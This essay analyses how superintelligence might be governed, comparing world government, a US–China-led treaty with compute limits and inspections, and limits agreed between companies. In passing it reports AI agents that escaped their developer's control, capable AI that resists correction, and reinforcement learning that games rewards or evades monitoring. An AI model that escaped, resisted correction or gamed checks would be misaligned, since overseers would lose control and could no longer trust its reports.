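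All the designs that give AI a role depend on alignment working. An AI that ignores its constitution can't be trusted to refuse a tyrant's orders or to inspect other AIs. Rost assumes an AI that at least tries to carry out its task, and accepts that the whole analysis is "moot" if it doesn't.

The evidence from 2026 doesn't justify that assumption. Rost found no demonstrated way to make a highly capable AI accept correction it could resist. Rost also noted that tools for examining a model's internal workings could identify individual features but not explain its decisions. The OpenAI agents that escaped in the spring were not superintelligent, and the company had strong reasons to keep them under control.

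A world government founded before alignment improves would therefore be safer with human soldiers and with inspectors who don't need to trust an AI. It would be slower and weaker than one that used AI freely, and it could not resist a country with a robot army for long. So its ban would have to cover military AI from the start, the part powerful countries would be least willing to accept.

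## Could a treaty do the job without a world government?

A treaty could probably hold back superintelligence for some years, as long as building it takes large data centres that inspectors can find. The United States and China would have to lead the treaty and coerce countries that refused to join. The most detailed draft already gives both countries something close to a government's power over everyone else's AI. If dangerous systems became cheaper to build, that power would have to grow.

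### A halt led by the United States and China

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a halt that could last for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They call their figures guesses. The treaty would work like this:

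1. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, governs by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and either country can veto its decisions.
2. Members ban any training run of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs are free.
3. Within 120 days, members register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors also track new chips from the factory to the data centre, and members normally refuse to sell any to non-members.
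4. Inspectors, cameras and power meters check what the registered chips are doing. Owners may keep running existing AI, but must switch off any chips whose use nobody can verify.
5. Members outlaw research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research on better AI chips. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers and monitor where they work.
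6. If the Council suspects a hidden project, the member concerned must admit inspectors within 24 hours. Members offer asylum to whistleblowers.
7. If a country persists, members turn first to measures such as sanctions, unless there is no time. As a last resort, any member may sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware, even in a country that never joined. It may not annex territory or overthrow the government, and other members promise not to retaliate.

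The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. Sixteen H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to reach 10²⁴, so breaking the ban with an unregistered cluster would be slow. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 chips, but that clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. Inspectors can also make training harder to hide by limiting the speed of the cables between chips. With the methods of 2025, chips had to exchange data much faster to train an AI than to run one, so slow cables would let them run an AI but not train one.

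The draft is weaker at controlling what existing AI systems do. In 2025 its designers did not think it was obvious that these systems could do much to help create superintelligence. That is less reassuring now, since Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports that AI has begun to automate more of the work of building its successors. Inspectors would therefore have to know what each AI was working on, which is much more intrusive than checking whether anyone is training a new one.

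Scher and colleagues accept that governments don't yet want such a treaty and suggest building up to it in stages. They list a hotline between American and Chinese officials as one early step, which resembles the channel for AI incidents that Trump and Xi agreed to open in September 2026.

### Is AI like the ozone layer?

In his Cato Institute essay, Somin argues that a few major powers can solve global problems without a government above them. The United States, the European Union, India, Japan and China produce most greenhouse gases, so an agreement among them would greatly reduce emissions even if smaller countries did nothing. Each of the five is so large that the agreement would collapse without it, so none could safely leave the work to the others. They might still disagree about what to do, but Somin points out that a world government would have the same disagreements.

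His examples are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which countries phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has reduced trade barriers with only modest limits on sovereignty.

AI resembles these cases in that a few countries control the supply of something everyone needs. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print them. The Montreal Protocol barred members from trading in the restricted chemicals with non-members, which gave countries a reason to join. An embargo on chip sales to non-members would give countries the same reason to join an AI treaty.

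However, a country could gain far more by cheating on an AI treaty than on an ozone or trade agreement. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, had been rising for several years. Other researchers traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell. The ozone layer could withstand a few years of cheating, but a single successful violation might be enough to end a ban on superintelligence. The WTO lets a country that wins a dispute raise its own tariffs against the offender. That deters cheating because the two countries will still be trading the next year, but a country with superintelligence might have nothing to fear from retaliation.

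Members must therefore respond before the cheat finishes, and they may have little time. If chips run as fast as the draft assumes, a government that took over a data centre with 100,000 H100s could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days. That is more than Anthropic used for most of the Claude models it released in 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The draft gives a suspected country five days to explain and 24 hours to admit inspectors, which would leave members about six days to decide on and carry out an attack. Inspectors already at the site would notice sooner, and members could skip steps in an emergency. Scher and colleagues say that dismantling the chips and chip factories might extend the warning to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI they already use.

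The United States and China could also start a halt by themselves, but they would need to restrain other countries to maintain it. Somin can ignore small countries that free ride on a climate agreement because their emissions do little harm, but one small country with a superintelligence could endanger everyone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped without restraining anyone else, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

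Finally, dangerous AI is getting easier to build, because the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today would fit under the 10²⁴ limit in just over four years (3^4.2 ≈ 100). About four years after that, 16 unregistered H100s could train it in a week. A single invention can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to almost two years of progress at that rate.

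That is why the draft restricts research as well as chips. If the restrictions slowed this progress to a tenth of its usual pace, the eight years would become more than 80. But research is harder to police than data centres. The leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them, yet a handful of people with ordinary computers could work unnoticed on a different approach to AI.

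Somin's argument therefore works best for the next few years, while AI still depends on a few suppliers and very large data centres. Even then, the major powers would have to stop every other country from trying, which his examples didn't require.

### Would it break, or leave two countries in charge?

Advocates of a world government think a treaty without a common enforcer will eventually break. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons. North Korea left the treaty and built them too. In 2019 the United States withdrew from a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, accusing Russia of violating it.

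The draft makes leaving much harder. A country must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips before it leaves. If it later tries to build superintelligence, members may still attack it.

These rules would restrain the two leading countries, the United States and China, much less than any other. A surprise inspection needs the consent of the whole Council, so the United States could block one in Texas and China could block one in Shanghai. The Council presumably could not find either country in violation without that country's consent. Each would instead rely on its own spies and on the right of any member to act alone, so enforcement between them would depend on threats between two nuclear powers.

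Advocates of world government are right that the treaty has no common enforcer. But a federation would also have trouble enforcing its rules unless its members had first given up their weapons. The treaty's fragility is therefore a good argument for a world government only if that government also solves the problem of national armies.

Their complaint about fairness is stronger. Under the draft, the United States and China, which have about 21% of the world's people, can amend the treaty between themselves, while other members can only make recommendations. Scher and colleagues reply that no agreement can work without these two countries, that others may join the Council, and that a small group can adapt the rules quickly. This is a reasonable description of who has power, but they don't explain why Brazilians or Nigerians should accept laws from a body in which they have no vote. Governments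 that resent the rules may also help others evade them.

A joint project to build AI has a similar problem. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the plan that would give the United States 52% of the votes, would let members train models using up to 10²⁷ operations without permission. That is 1,000 times the limit in the other draft, because Forethought wants countries to build AGI together rather than prevent superintelligence. Its author has since become more hesitant about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives might solve alignment.

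### When does a treaty body become a government?

Critics of world government have reason to worry about strict treaties too. Somin warns that as global institutions become more powerful and centralised, they are more likely to turn into a world state "in all but name". He thinks a disguised world government might be more dangerous than an open one, because voters would be less likely to notice it and organise against it. His argument for cooperation among a few powers therefore does not support every treaty they might write.

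A treaty body starts to become a government when it can impose new rules on a country without its consent, or act inside that country against its wishes. The table applies this test to the draft's main powers.

| Power | Who decides | Does it cross the line? |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting registered data centres | Each country, when it joins | No |
| Punishing forbidden research | Each country, under its own laws | No |
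| Approving medium-sized training runs | American and Chinese inspectors | Partly, because foreign officials license companies directly |
| Amending the treaty for all members | The United States and China | Yes |
| Disabling chips by remote control | The United States and China | Yes |
| Using force against a country that never joined | Any member | Yes, although members use their own forces |

Intrusive inspection doesn't amount to government. The IAEA already watches nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras, yet it doesn't rule the countries it inspects. The limits on research come closer to government because the technical body can redefine what is forbidden. They would amount to government if that body could also arrest and try researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity,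 which could lead to an international court with that power.

Negotiators could fairly easily remove the power to amend the treaty without members' consent. Each country could ratify changes for itself, with urgent ones taking effect temporarily. The draft already lets the head of the technical body change a computing limit for 30 days in an emergency, after which the Council must approve the change. Negotiators could also give up remote control of chips, or let the host country veto its use. A country that broke the rules would then keep its computers running until others imposed sanctions or attacked.

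The power to use force against non-members is the hardest for a treaty to do without. Without it, any country could escape the ban by refusing to sign. Members could leave the decision to the UN Security Council, which can already authorise force against a country that threatens peace, but then Britain, France and Russia could also block action. To stop everyone reliably, a treaty would need at least this one power of government over countries that had never agreed to it.

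The result would still be much less than a full world government. The draft creates no world army or world taxes, and it leaves everything except AI to individual countries. For the United States and China, it would be mostly an ordinary treaty. For everyone else, it would be closer to a government for AI run by those two countries.

Two rulers offer some protection against dictatorship because a dictator in one country would not control the other. They offer much less if they cooperate to suppress everyone else. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of chips and researchers, but they think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company learned to control a superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would hold more power than anyone in history.

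The treaty body would also come under pressure to expand. If AI methods kept improving, ordinary home computers could eventually become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them all, and think it would be wrong to try. The treaty would then either fail or require the kind of police state that Barnett fears. An expiry date would limit this danger, but the draft has none. Its designers would lift the restrictions only after certain conditions were met, such as years of success in alignment research and a consensus that the methods work, and this might never happen.

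### Limits agreed between companies

AI companies could also agree on limits without waiting for a treaty. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed this in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limit could rise as safety methods and human capabilities improve. Before passing each threshold, a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the AI is doing.

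The proposal builds on a 22 November essay by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Pachocki wants companies to measure progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4, and a lower number means better prediction. Researchers usually report the logarithm of this number, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text.

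Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but warned that loss has serious drawbacks as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and error to write code or solve problems. The table gives figures for four OpenAI models that IT之家 reported from Kaplan's article. The capability score combines many tests of the finished model.

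| Model | Loss after pretraining | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also expects companies to game the measure, and fears that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can train a model to earn rewards in ways nobody intended. Kaplan would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and independent auditors inside the companies.

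A limit on computing, like the one in the draft treaty, covers reinforcement learning but not better methods that let a company build a stronger model with the same number of operations. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, making this point in favour of perplexity. Treaty negotiators would probably need both kinds of limit, and someone with the authority to revise them as the technology changed.

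Companies can act faster than governments, and no country has to give up sovereignty. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September, and Anthropic delayed its next one by at least six weeks. But companies have the same reason to cheat as countries do. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's perplexity figures, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about the same access as its internal risk teams have, which would help if its rivals did the same.

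Amodei thinks voluntary commitments are not enough because a single company that abandons them could endanger the public, as InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reported. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published hours before OpenAI's statement, outlines an American law that would let the government block unsafe models. Companies might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait. Representative Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and repeated his call for a ban, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

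An American law would not bind Chinese companies. Amodei wants tighter controls on chips going to China, so that American companies can slow down without losing their lead. This is nearly the opposite of a treaty in which the United States gives up its lead and the two countries inspect each other. Amodei's approach requires less of American politicians, but China would have little reason to slow down too.

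Altman and Brockman write that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. They accept that applying common standards will take "some degree of judgment", but they have not said who should exercise it or what should happen to a company that refuses to stop.
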